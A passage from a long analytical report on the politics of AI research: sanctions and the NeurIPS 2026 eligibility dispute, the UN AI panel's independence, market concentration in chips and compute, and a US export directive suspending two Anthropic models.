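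The Caixin summary is wrong about all five companies. They are on a different Treasury list, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List, which bars Americans from trading the companies' shares but not from dealing with them in other ways. OFAC's search tool returns names from both lists, which explains the confusion. The Wire China's description of the database, with its telecom firms and the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, matches the Non-SDN list. That list also makes sense of a sentence in NeurIPS's corrected policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, that welcomes submissions from institutions the US government classes as "Non-SDN".

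The Pentagon also keeps a list, named after Section 1286 of a defence act, of foreign institutions it considers risky research partners. According to *US' academic McCarthyism self-harming* (Li, 2026), an opinion piece in the state newspaper China Daily, 88 of the list's 130 entries are Chinese.

| US list | Agency | Main effect | Chinese examples | Barred from NeurIPS by the corrected rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
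| SDN list | Treasury | Americans may generally not deal with the listed person | Spacety China, a satellite company | Yes |
| Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Americans may not trade in the company's shares | Huawei, SMIC, China Telecom, DJI, SenseTime, Megvii, CloudWalk, Hikvision | No |
| Entity List | Commerce | Sellers need a licence to supply controlled goods and technology | Huawei, SMIC, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision, DJI, Harbin Institute of Technology, Beihang | No |
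| Section 1286 list | Defense | US universities that work with the institution risk losing federal funding | 88 institutions | No |

Tang puts the number of Chinese entities on the SDN list at about 873, which may well be correct, but few of them would ever submit a machine-learning paper. The Treasury typically lists Chinese companies for activities such as buying Iranian oil, supplying Russia's arms industry or shipping ingredients for fentanyl. It sanctioned Spacety China in 2023 for providing radar images of Ukraine to Russia's Wagner mercenaries. No Chinese university was publicly on the list in March, according to Caixin Global. Harbin and Beihang are on the Commerce Department's list, which OFAC's tool does not search, so NeurIPS would not have barred them even if it had applied the mistaken link literally.

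The corrected rule still applies beyond the listed bodies. NeurIPS refuses papers from anyone it "reasonably believes" represents or is affiliated with an SDN, so one such co-author could disqualify a paper by ten people.

### Why peer review can count as a service

The ban on dealing with people on the SDN list covers services, even free ones. A reviewer who finds a gap in a proof and suggests how to close it gives the author something of value, so lawyers worry more about reviewing a sanctioned author's paper than about reading or citing it.

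Congress has protected publishing from sanctions since 1988, when it passed the Berman Amendment. The amendment, which was extended in 1994, bars the president from using the main sanctions statutes to restrict trade in "information or informational materials". OFAC reads this exemption as covering existing, finished works, but not improvements that an American makes to them. An American who helps to edit an Iranian journal may therefore need a licence, even though an American library can buy the journal without one.

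In 2003 OFAC applied this reading to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large US professional society and publisher, and told it that it needed a licence to edit papers from embargoed countries. OFAC reversed that ruling in 2004, and according to The Transmitter, the IEEE's journals could then continue reviewing and copy-editing papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan. Caixin Global reports that OFAC still regarded substantial rewriting, or co-writing a paper with a sanctioned party, as a possible offence. After publishers sued, OFAC also issued a general licence, which applies without an application, for most ordinary publishing with authors in Cuba, Iran and Sudan.

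The corrected NeurIPS policy may therefore be stricter than the law. It treats peer review, editing and publishing for an SDN as "strictly prohibited", whereas OFAC's 2004 decision treated ordinary peer review as permissible. But that decision concerned authors who lived in embargoed countries, and a careful lawyer could doubt whether it protects a review for someone whom the Treasury has listed by name. The Treasury can also impose civil penalties without proving that the offender meant to break the rules, which gives a non-profit foundation good reason to stay well inside them. (The policy also places OFAC in the State Department, so its drafters were perhaps not sanctions specialists.)

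Yasser Roudi, a neuroscientist at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could at least have mentioned whether the organisers had asked OFAC for a waiver. This is sensible, because OFAC grants licences for particular transactions, and a refusal would show that the obstacle was the government and not the foundation's caution. NeurIPS defends its rule by saying that the IEEE, the Association for Computing Machinery and other international conferences already follow the same one.

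The IEEE's later restrictions on Huawei had a different legal cause. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, and the IEEE told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review papers or handle them as editors. Sending an unpublished manuscript to a reviewer at Huawei might count as an export, because the manuscript might contain controlled technology. Huawei's engineers could still publish. Chinese academics resigned from editorial boards in protest, and the China Computer Federation suspended its dealings with one of the IEEE's societies. The IEEE lifted the restrictions within days, after what it described as clarification from the Commerce Department. The Star attributes the reversal to the opposition of Chinese academics. Both explanations can be true, since the protest gave the IEEE an urgent reason to ask for clarification.

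In both 2019 and 2026, an American organisation at first assumed that US law excluded far more people than it did, then backed down within about a week. The protests worked because the organisations could back down without breaking the law. They would probably have failed if the Treasury had put Huawei itself on the SDN list.

### The conference in December

NeurIPS opened in Sydney on 6 December, with smaller gatherings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 December. NeurIPS does not appear to have published a breakdown of papers or attendance by country, so any estimate of the boycott's effect on Chinese participation has to rely on totals and a few individual cases.

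The totals show no sign of a successful boycott. In *NeurIPS 2026*, a survey for the cloud company Nebius, Sokolov and Kogan (2026) count 7,896 main-track papers and about 35,000 attendees. The main track accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), so the number of papers rose by 49 per cent. KrASIA put attendance in 2025 at roughly 25,000.

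If Chinese institutions supplied a third of the papers in 2025, they supplied about 1,760 and everyone else about 3,530. If the Chinese institutions had then all stayed away, everyone else would have had to more than double their total, to 7,896. Even if the Chinese number had stayed the same, the rest would have had to grow by 74 per cent, compared with 38 per cent growth in total submissions the year before. A large fall in Chinese papers is therefore unlikely. AI tools now make papers much easier to write, though, and unusual growth elsewhere could hide a moderate fall. The conference's separate track for position papers rejected 178 of its 969 submissions after checking them for AI-written text.

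The programme also includes prominent Chinese participants. Tie-Yan Liu, who leads Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, was to give the opening invited talk in Sydney on 8 December. According to NetEase's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), no serving scholar at a university or research institute in mainland China had previously given an individual invited talk at the main venue. In late November the conference still listed organisers from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. These people either did not expect to suffer for taking part or accepted the risk. But they are senior, and a doctoral student whose next grant depends on a committee may have decided differently.

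The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its measures in place after the apology, and there is no sign that it has lifted them since. CAST and other national bodies also approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss how to make the conferences more competitive. If that effort succeeds, it could matter more than the boycott, because authors would have somewhere else to publish.

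The China Computer Federation, whose conference grades Chinese universities use in promotions, recently lowered IJCAI, a long-established general AI conference, from A to B. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* reports that China still sent more than 4,000 papers to the August 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60 per cent of the total, and concludes that the grades influence authors less than people assume. A lower grade is a much weaker signal than a call to stay away, so the finding may not fully apply to NeurIPS.

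Chinese researchers had more difficulty getting to Bremen. They made up 26 per cent of registrations, the largest group, but few were visible in the halls. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of this to German visa officers in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants. Neither American sanctions nor a Chinese boycott was a cause.

### The argument for open participation

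People who want conferences to ignore politics usually argue that knowledge is a common good, which everyone can use without leaving less for others, and that an author's nationality or employer is irrelevant to whether a paper is correct or important. They conclude that venues that exist to judge papers should disregard both nationality and employer. CAST relied on the first premise when it called science "a commonwealth of humanity". NeurIPS already applies the second by hiding authors' names from reviewers.

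The usual objection to the first step is dual use, where the same result can serve civilian and military purposes. Even Li's polemic against American research security accepts that governments have a legitimate responsibility to protect sensitive military technology. Li objects that the US government treats affiliation as evidence of wrongdoing instead of examining each project. According to Li, the Pentagon announced on 19 October that 30 US universities had ended their partnerships with institutions on the Section 1286 list, after an August directive threatened their federal funding. Examining each project would be fairer and more precise, but an official could reply that a university with close military ties can move people and results between projects after the check, and that nobody has the staff to track them.

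Dual use is a much better reason for restricting a joint laboratory than for restricting an open conference. In a joint laboratory, each side learns unpublished skills from the other. When a Huawei engineer submits a paper to NeurIPS, knowledge passes mainly from Huawei to everyone else, including the Pentagon. The engineer gets some expert comments, some prestige and the chance to meet people. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called the original NeurIPS wording "pointless and self-destructive", which seems right on security grounds.

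The second step is true but proves less than its supporters need. Sanctions are meant to make life harder for a person or company until its behaviour changes, whatever the quality of its research, and every exception for something the target values weakens them. Scientists have sometimes chosen exclusion themselves. CERN, the European physics laboratory that kept working with Soviet scientists through the Cold War, ended its cooperation with Russian institutions in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. It let Russian physicists employed elsewhere stay. Many people find that distinction fair because people can to some extent choose their employer but not their nationality. But a student rarely chooses where every co-author works, so a rule based on affiliation can punish people for connections they barely have.

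Even someone who accepts both steps has to deal with the law of the country where a conference is registered. Some researchers responded to the March handbook by proposing that the NeurIPS Foundation leave the United States, and Zador and Roudi both told The Transmitter that they would favour holding conferences elsewhere. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open design standard for computer chips, similarly moved its registration to Switzerland in 2020 because members feared American trade restrictions. Moving would protect NeurIPS from some mistakes and some future laws, but US sanctions would still bind reviewers who are American citizens or residents, wherever they are, and a machine learning conference without them would lose much of its expertise. Switzerland and Australia also have their own sanctions lists.

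Changing the place of registration does not remove visa barriers. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because American visas are hard to get. This year's organisers divided the conference among three continents to make it more accessible, which gives a researcher refused by one country another chance. The refusals in Guangzhou show that visa problems can also keep many authors from attending at a European venue.

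One day after calling on scholars to "defend the independence and purity of academic research", as Tang reported it, CAST made the value of a paper in its funding competitions depend on the politics of the venue. A good paper accepted by NeurIPS in 2026 is no worse than one accepted in 2025. CAST could answer that a boycott, like a strike, is a temporary breach that restores the normal rule, and the speed of the apology supports this defence. The defence is weak for what CAST did afterwards, because by the evening of 27 March the remaining restriction was one that NeurIPS shared with the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery. CAST's penalty still applies only to NeurIPS, and it mostly harms Chinese authors.

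Lijun Wu, a Chinese researcher on the organising committee of NeurIPS 2026, made a better case for continued distance, writing after the dispute that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others". An American foundation had alarmed thousands of Chinese authors through a mistaken link, and a change in the SDN list could actually exclude some of them. That is a good reason to build strong conferences in Asia, but not to give researchers less credit for publishing elsewhere. A Chinese conference would also be subject to Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and the authorities' control over who may travel. According to The Standard, China has reportedly barred two executives of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country while regulators review its sale to Meta.

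No venue, then, can offer participation wholly free of politics. Organisers can still limit exclusions to those the law requires, and in March they discovered that it required far fewer than they had thought.

### Who decides what the UN's AI panel concludes

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers better evidence than a conference on whether politics can be kept out of conclusions, because it has to reach a common view, which a conference does not. Its 40 members serve "in their personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution" (UN, 2026). The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

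Under a General Assembly resolution of August 2025, the panel is to produce summaries that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. It may report that a safeguard fails, but it should not tell states to ban the product. Its scope also excludes military uses. Governments therefore ruled out what may be the most contentious subject in AI before the panel's scientists began writing, which limits the panel's conclusions more effectively than editing them would.

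Candidates for the panel applied through an open call. The Secretary-General then proposed a list of 40, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN staff. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation objected that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role, but American scientists still sit on it. Politics influenced who takes part, since a limit per country is a political device, but the limit is meant to stop any one country from controlling the findings.

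The panel's funding is a weaker safeguard of its independence. The resolution provides for staff support from existing UN resources, which depend on member states' dues, and the largest contributor voted against the resolution. A government that dislikes the findings cannot rewrite the panel's reports, but it can help reduce funding for the panel's support staff. Members also return to employers who may reward or punish them for what they sign. Serving in a personal capacity offers less protection to a scientist whose university is accountable to a ruling party, or whose laboratory depends on corporate grants, than to a tenured professor with neither constraint.

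The most direct published criticism comes from McNeil (2026), who writes in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that the panel's claims to independence "require further substantiation". McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University who has studied the UN's language on AI since 2019, argues that the panel's questions are political from the start, but does not allege that any government or company interfered. Evidence alone cannot settle how a poor country should attract investment or build computing capacity, and a promise to avoid undue optimism or pessimism does not define what counts as a benefit. McNeil also finds that the panel, like earlier UN bodies, treats the worldwide spread of AI as necessary, even while it warns about dependence on a few companies.

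This criticism is partly right. A panel that takes no instructions from its sponsor can still inherit the sponsor's assumptions, and members whom the UN selected from volunteers are perhaps unlikely to doubt that the UN should promote AI for development. McNeil also reports that the panel proposes a Global AI Fund under UN auspices and, if so, it has already come close to prescribing policy. But agreeing with the UN doesn't prove that the panel lacks independence, because independent experts might reach the same view from the evidence. Its independence would be easier to judge if we knew whether members may publish dissents, who drafted the passages on investment and what interests each member has declared.

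The panel's public statements do not seem diplomatically cautious. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said at the launch that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, added that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Few governments with large AI industries would have approved Ressa's statement. But it is also a political judgment, and such judgments let critics treat the panel as another party to the dispute.

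### How the climate panel differs

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has states as its members and gives governments a much larger part in its conclusions. Scientists write the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. Most ministers and journalists read the short summary for policymakers, which government delegates approve line by line in a meeting with the authors. A sentence stays only if no government maintains an objection, and the authors can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters.

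The authors' veto protects against false statements but not against omissions. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates removed from a summary the figures that grouped emissions by countries' income, because several governments feared the groupings would be used against them in treaty negotiations. They also cut most of the section on international cooperation, and Robert Stavins, one of its lead authors, complained publicly that only uncontroversial text had survived. The deleted material remained in the longer report, where far fewer people would see it.

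In return for this influence, governments find it harder to dispute the science later because they have agreed to every sentence. The evidence for that benefit is mixed. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 degrees of warming, which committed them to its wording but not to acting on it. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

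The AI panel has made the opposite choice. States voted on its members but do not approve its text, so no delegation can delete a finding about its own companies. But no delegation has endorsed the findings either, and Washington can dismiss the report as the work of a body it opposed. Line-by-line approval would probably not have won over the United States, and it would have let Washington and Beijing each veto the passages that concern them most.

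Speed is another reason not to copy the IPCC, which takes five to seven years to produce a full set of reports, whereas the AI panel is supposed to report every year. The AI panel's preliminary report warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. A week spent negotiating the wording would add to that delay.

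## Technological monopoly

The UN panel's preliminary report also covers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries. Whether its figures prove the existence of the "unreasonable technological monopolies" that the sixteen societies oppose depends on how "monopoly" is defined, and economists use the word more narrowly than politicians do.

### What economists mean by monopoly

A monopolist is the only seller of a product that has no close substitute. Barriers to entry, such as patents or the cost of a factory, keep newcomers out, so the monopolist can choose its price. A wheat farmer who asks 10 per cent more than the going rate sells nothing, whereas a monopolist who does the same loses only some of its customers. The Lerner index expresses this power over price as

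L = (P − C) ÷ P

where P is the price and C the cost of making one more unit. Strong competition pushes the index towards 0. Jackson and Hogg (2025), in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background paper for the OECD's competition committee, report that the American chip designer Nvidia has a gross margin of more than 70 per cent. At that margin, a product that costs $3,000 to make sells for at least $10,000. Gross margin is only a rough guide to the Lerner index, though. Some software companies have margins as high despite plenty of rivals, because another copy of a program costs almost nothing.

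A company's market share depends on which products count as part of the market. To decide this, competition authorities usually ask whether a single company controlling a whole group of products could profit from a lasting price rise of about 5 per cent. If too many buyers would switch to something else, the authorities add those substitutes to the group. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share varies widely with the definition. Jackson and Hogg's figures for 2024 give it more than 60 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking and 90 per cent of the most advanced part of it. TSMC also says that its technology went into 99 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips that do the intensive calculations for AI.

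In political language, the monopolist can be a whole country. The April call contains no accusation against anyone, but it mentions monopoly alongside "hegemony", a word that Chinese diplomats mostly use about the United States. Calling a country a monopolist makes more sense as a claim about its government, which can order all its companies to stop selling to the same customer. Taken literally, it is a mistake, since a country does not sell chips or set their price, and its companies may be each other's fiercest competitors. The broader definition of technological monopoly, under which others have no practical substitute, can apply to both companies and countries. It also covers markets with two or three sellers, which economists call oligopolies.

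### From lithography machines to models

The Dutch company ASML has the purest monopoly in AI. It is the only seller of lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. These machines project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the finest patterns require this light. ASML's older competitors, Nikon and Canon, never brought such a machine to market. ASML has strengthened its position by buying several of its suppliers and a 24.9 per cent stake in the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts.

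TSMC uses these machines to make chips for other companies. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced chips, and Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of its newest ones in the United States after investing $32 billion. However, both need years and enormous sums to catch up with TSMC.

Nvidia designs its chips and pays others to make them. Jackson and Hogg put its share of AI GPUs, the most common type of accelerator, at over 80 per cent, while *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment*, from the German think tank cep, puts it at up to 92 per cent. Both estimates leave out the custom chips that Google, Amazon and others design for themselves. Google can use its own chips instead of Nvidia's, but in 2025 most outsiders could only rent them through Google's cloud, so a university that wanted to own its hardware could not choose them. Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, the software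 platform for which programmers have written AI code for years. A customer who switches to another company's chips may have to adapt that code.

Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory to access data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate that market, and SK Hynix alone has more than half of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have over 60 per cent of the cloud services market, though this figure includes ordinary business computing. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave rent out only AI compute, and Oracle has signed a $300 billion contract with OpenAI.

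The market for models is much more open. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that a company typically stays at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months. The supply chain is therefore most concentrated in machinery and least concentrated in models. The companies at its most concentrated stages are Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean as well as American, so "American monopoly" is a poor description of the chain, even if the US government has a lot of influence over the governments that host it.

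### Where the UN panel's figures come from

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that a single provider has 80 per cent or more of the world market at some steps, and gives ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as examples. The panel took this estimate from Jackson and Hogg, who warn that they did not define the markets formally and that the shares "may not therefore relate to economic markets". The panel also reports that the three largest sellers of access to models together have more than 60 per cent of that market. Jackson and Hogg left model development out of their study, so this number seems to come from another source, which the panel does not name. A share this large is compatible with the quick turnover that the OECD found, because the same few companies may keep overtaking each other.

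The panel's division of computing power (75 per cent in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent elsewhere) comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements and existing lists for systems that came into use up to early 2025, and based the country shares on 470 of them. A system qualified if, when it started up, it had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system at the time, so the list can include a small machine from 2019 and omit a much bigger one from 2025. The panel's description of these systems as the 500 largest known clusters is therefore not quite right.

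The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe its overall distribution is still broadly representative, but they have little information on Google's chips, so the dataset may understate the American share. It also classifies machines by location rather than by user, so servers in Virginia count as American even if a Brazilian company rents them.

The age of the data is a bigger problem. At the growth rate Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, capacity would have increased almost fivefold between early 2025 and the panel's report in July 2026. Newer estimates are similar, however. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports figures that the research organisation Epoch AI derived mainly from customs records. The United States acquired 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022, and 78 per cent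 of that added in the first half of 2026. China has about 10 per cent of the performance but 18 per cent of the chips, so the average chip in China does about half as much as the average chip elsewhere. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that only three of the sixty or so largest AI data centres, finished or under construction, are in China.

A Chinese estimate makes the American lead look smaller. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who puts the United States at 46 per cent of global computing capacity and China at 21 per cent. Wu apparently counts computing of every kind, including servers of little use for training models.

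The panel takes its figures for notable models from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which counted 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The Index has for years taken its list from Epoch AI, whose staff include a model if, for instance, it advanced the state of the art, attracted many citations or cost a lot to train. The count therefore depends partly on their judgement, and each model counts once, however many people use it. Notable models need not be frontier models, so the 13 from the rest of the world need not all rival the best American ones.

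Private companies produced about 97 of these 107 models, or 91 per cent. Their share of the compute in Pilz and colleagues' dataset also rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Universities and governments evidently play a much smaller part in AI development than they used to. These shares are not evidence of monopoly, though, because the 97 models could have come from 50 competing companies.

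### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Regulators often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one supplier has an index of 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers has an index of 10 × 10², or 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would make a market just as concentrated.

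For the panel's compute figures, the United States contributes 75² = 5,625 and China 15² = 225, which sum to 5,850. The remaining 10 per cent adds almost nothing if many countries share it and 10² = 100 if one country has it all, so the total is between about 5,850 and 5,950. The same method gives a range for each of the other estimates.

| What is counted | US, China, rest (%) | Index | Equivalent number of equal countries |
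|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in known clusters, Pilz and colleagues | 75, 15, 10 | 5,850 to 5,950 | 1.7 |
| AI compute since 2022, Epoch AI in 何 | 72, 10, 18 | 5,280 to 5,610 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Notable models in 2025, Stanford HAI | 55, 33, 12 | 4,110 to 4,260 | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Computing capacity, Wu in Li | 46, 21, 33 | 2,560 to 3,650 | 2.7 to 3.9 |

(The second row assumes that Epoch's shares for the two countries cover the same period.)

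The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if the index is above 1,800. In the 2010 version, the threshold was 2,500. The index is above both thresholds in every row, though in the last row it might be only just above 2,500. Regulators use these thresholds to decide which mergers to examine. A merger becomes suspect if the index is above 1,800 and the merger would raise it by more than 100 points. A company that is already large does not break the law just by being in a highly concentrated market.

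A more basic difficulty is that the index by country counts competing companies as a single firm. Suppose that five American companies each own 15 per cent of the world's compute, three Chinese companies own 5 per cent each, and many small owners share the rest. The index by company is 5 × 225 + 3 × 25, or about 1,200, which the guidelines would call moderately concentrated. The index by country is still at least 5,850. A customer overcharged by one American company can go to the other four, unless a law or an official order makes all five refuse. The country index is therefore a better guide to how much compute a few governments could control than to anyone's power over prices.

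It also misses the monopolies that do exist. The index for extreme ultraviolet lithography is 10,000, yet every row of the table groups the Netherlands under "the rest of the world".

### When a monopoly is unreasonable

The societies do not define "unreasonable", but competition law distinguishes acceptable monopolies from unacceptable ones. In the United States, a company may win a monopoly with a better product, but may not get or keep one by shutting out its rivals. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also permits dominance and prohibits its abuse, for example through unfairly high prices or a refusal to deal without good reason. The OECD notes that market leaders in AI infrastructure can often make legal monopoly profits from their innovations.

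Some conduct would worry regulators in any of these systems. Jackson and Hogg mention rebates with conditions that keep rivals too small to compete, and buying promising start-ups to eliminate them. Refusing to license a technology is normally legal, but it can be illegal in exceptional cases where a dominant company controls something that others need in order to compete. In the EU's case against Microsoft, for example, rival makers of server software needed specifications from Microsoft to make their products work with Windows. By these standards, a monopoly is unreasonable if its owner blocks competitors or withholds an essential product without a good reason. ASML's invention of a machine that nobody else could build would pass, but its later treatment of customers would have to be judged separately.

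Many people who think the concentration of AI is unjust object to how its benefits are distributed, as well as to misconduct. Frontier models were trained on text written by people all over the world, yet most of the profit goes to shareholders in a few countries. The panel warns that dominant firms can charge "significant rents", which are payments beyond what they need to stay in business. If AI also shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, governments that rely on taxing wages will lose revenue. Current systems reflect only a small part of the world's languages and cultures, so some customers may pay the same price for a worse product.

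These are mainly complaints about distribution, and most of them would remain even if fifty American companies competed. Splitting Nvidia into three could make chips cheaper in Kenya, but the profits would still go to California. Someone who accepts the argument from justice should therefore care less about the number of suppliers than about who owns them, who can buy from them and on what terms.

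Economists raise a different objection, that having few producers may be efficient. Suppose a new chip costs $10 billion to design and $5,000 a unit to make. One company that sells four million of them has an average cost of $7,500. If four companies each design their own and sell a million, the average is $15,000. The hardware in the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025 was worth about $7 billion, and Pilz and colleagues calculate that its successor in 2030 will cost $200 billion if current trends continue. Few countries could afford to duplicate that, even if nobody tried to stop them. But the single company in the example could keep nearly all the savings, because it could charge almost $15,000 before a competitor a quarter of its size found it worthwhile to enter.

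High profits also pay for research. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia together spent almost $20 billion on it in 2024, and Jackson and Hogg describe companies competing through innovation to become the dominant supplier for the next decade. Without the prospect of dominance, they might invest less. But Nvidia alone earned about $73 billion in profit in the year to January 2025, far more than all three companies spent on research. Investors could reply that they need large gains from the few chip designers that succeed to offset their losses on the many that fail. This is a good reason to let an innovator profit for some years, but a weaker one once the innovator spends its money on keeping competitors out.

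Cheap Chinese models are the best evidence that newcomers can still enter the market. The leading Chinese models cost about a quarter as much per token as their American equivalents, according to a Chinese state institute's index reported in Science and Technology Daily. China's open models have also overtaken American ones in downloads and in the number of models other developers have built on them. The low prices may partly reflect lower quality or thin profits, and the institute itself ranks the United States ahead in programming, agents and mathematical reasoning, but American developers clearly face competition.

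Other countries have much weaker prospects of developing leading AI models than China, which has the world's second-largest stock of AI compute, a huge home market and many experienced engineers. The OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models still come from the United States or China. A start-up in Nairobi can build on a Chinese model, but it cannot develop a comparable one itself.

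Competitors are entering the chip market more slowly. Huawei had an estimated 28 per cent of the Chinese market for AI accelerators in 2025, about half of Nvidia's share. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 domestic accelerators that began operating in Zhengzhou this summer. If used only to run models, the cluster could meet 5 to 10 per cent of China's demand for that kind of computing. China therefore has a substitute for American chips, though apparently an inferior one, and buyers elsewhere have little access to it so far.

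### China's own monopolies

The AI industry also depends on minerals. Atradius, a trade-credit insurer, observes that a small number of firms and economies supply both the critical minerals and the key hardware. The International Energy Agency found in 2025 that China was the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals it studied, with an average share of about 70 per cent. A 70 per cent share alone contributes 4,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

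The US Geological Survey estimates that China produces about 99 per cent of the world's newly extracted gallium, a near-monopoly with an index of about 9,800. Manufacturers use gallium compounds in power electronics and in the lasers that carry data between servers. Markets for finished products can also be highly concentrated. The state institute that praised China's cheap models reports that China shipped 88.7 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025, which gives an index of at least 7,870. By this measure, both markets are more concentrated than compute.

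China's gallium industry grew large because of state support and low costs, not geological luck. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, which many countries do, but the world market is so small that a new foreign plant could fail if Chinese producers cut their prices. This barrier is easier to overcome than ASML's because other countries know how to extract gallium and mainly need a few years and a guaranteed buyer. The US-led Pax Silica group is one attempt to organise alternative suppliers.

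None of this refutes the societies' complaint, since a Chinese monopoly and an American one can both be unreasonable. But a consistent standard would be awkward for Beijing. If low costs and large scale justify China's dominance in refining, they also largely justify TSMC's in chips. If a monopoly becomes unreasonable when a government decides who may buy, the same objection applies to China's control of gallium, which has required export licences since 2023. Chinese officials could reply that the United States restricted advanced chips first, in 2022. That may explain the licences, but they also apply to buyers in countries that had no part in the dispute.

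## Concentrated control over advanced AI

Concentrated control over AI means that a few companies or governments can refuse people access to it, withdraw it later or dictate how they use it. This differs from monopoly, where the usual complaint is high prices, and it can exist even when companies compete. In June 2026, several American companies offered competing frontier models, yet the US Commerce Department made two of the best unavailable to everyone with a single letter.

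Companies control their own models. In April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, limited access to its new model Mythos to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Governments can have power over companies through licences, contracts or informal requests. The decision may rest with one minister or a few executives. These cases need different remedies, because a law that restrains an official does not restrain a chief executive, and having several companies offers little protection against an official they all obey.

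### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered its own foreign employees in the United States, but not permanent residents. The government feared that attackers could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to break into computer systems.

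American customers lost access the same evening because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking who logged in would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that businesses had built the models into their own software, where foreign colleagues and contractors could use them indirectly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. The company's older models kept working.

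Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, in confidence and without public consultation, that it needs a licence. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It based the directive on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

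It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

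Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access might amount to handing over the technology, because a rival can put enough questions to a model to train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. But under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable form of a program is not an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Sanctions law would be no easier to use, because of the same Berman Amendment that protects journals. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government and thought export law might at least cover answers containing information necessary for a cyberattack.

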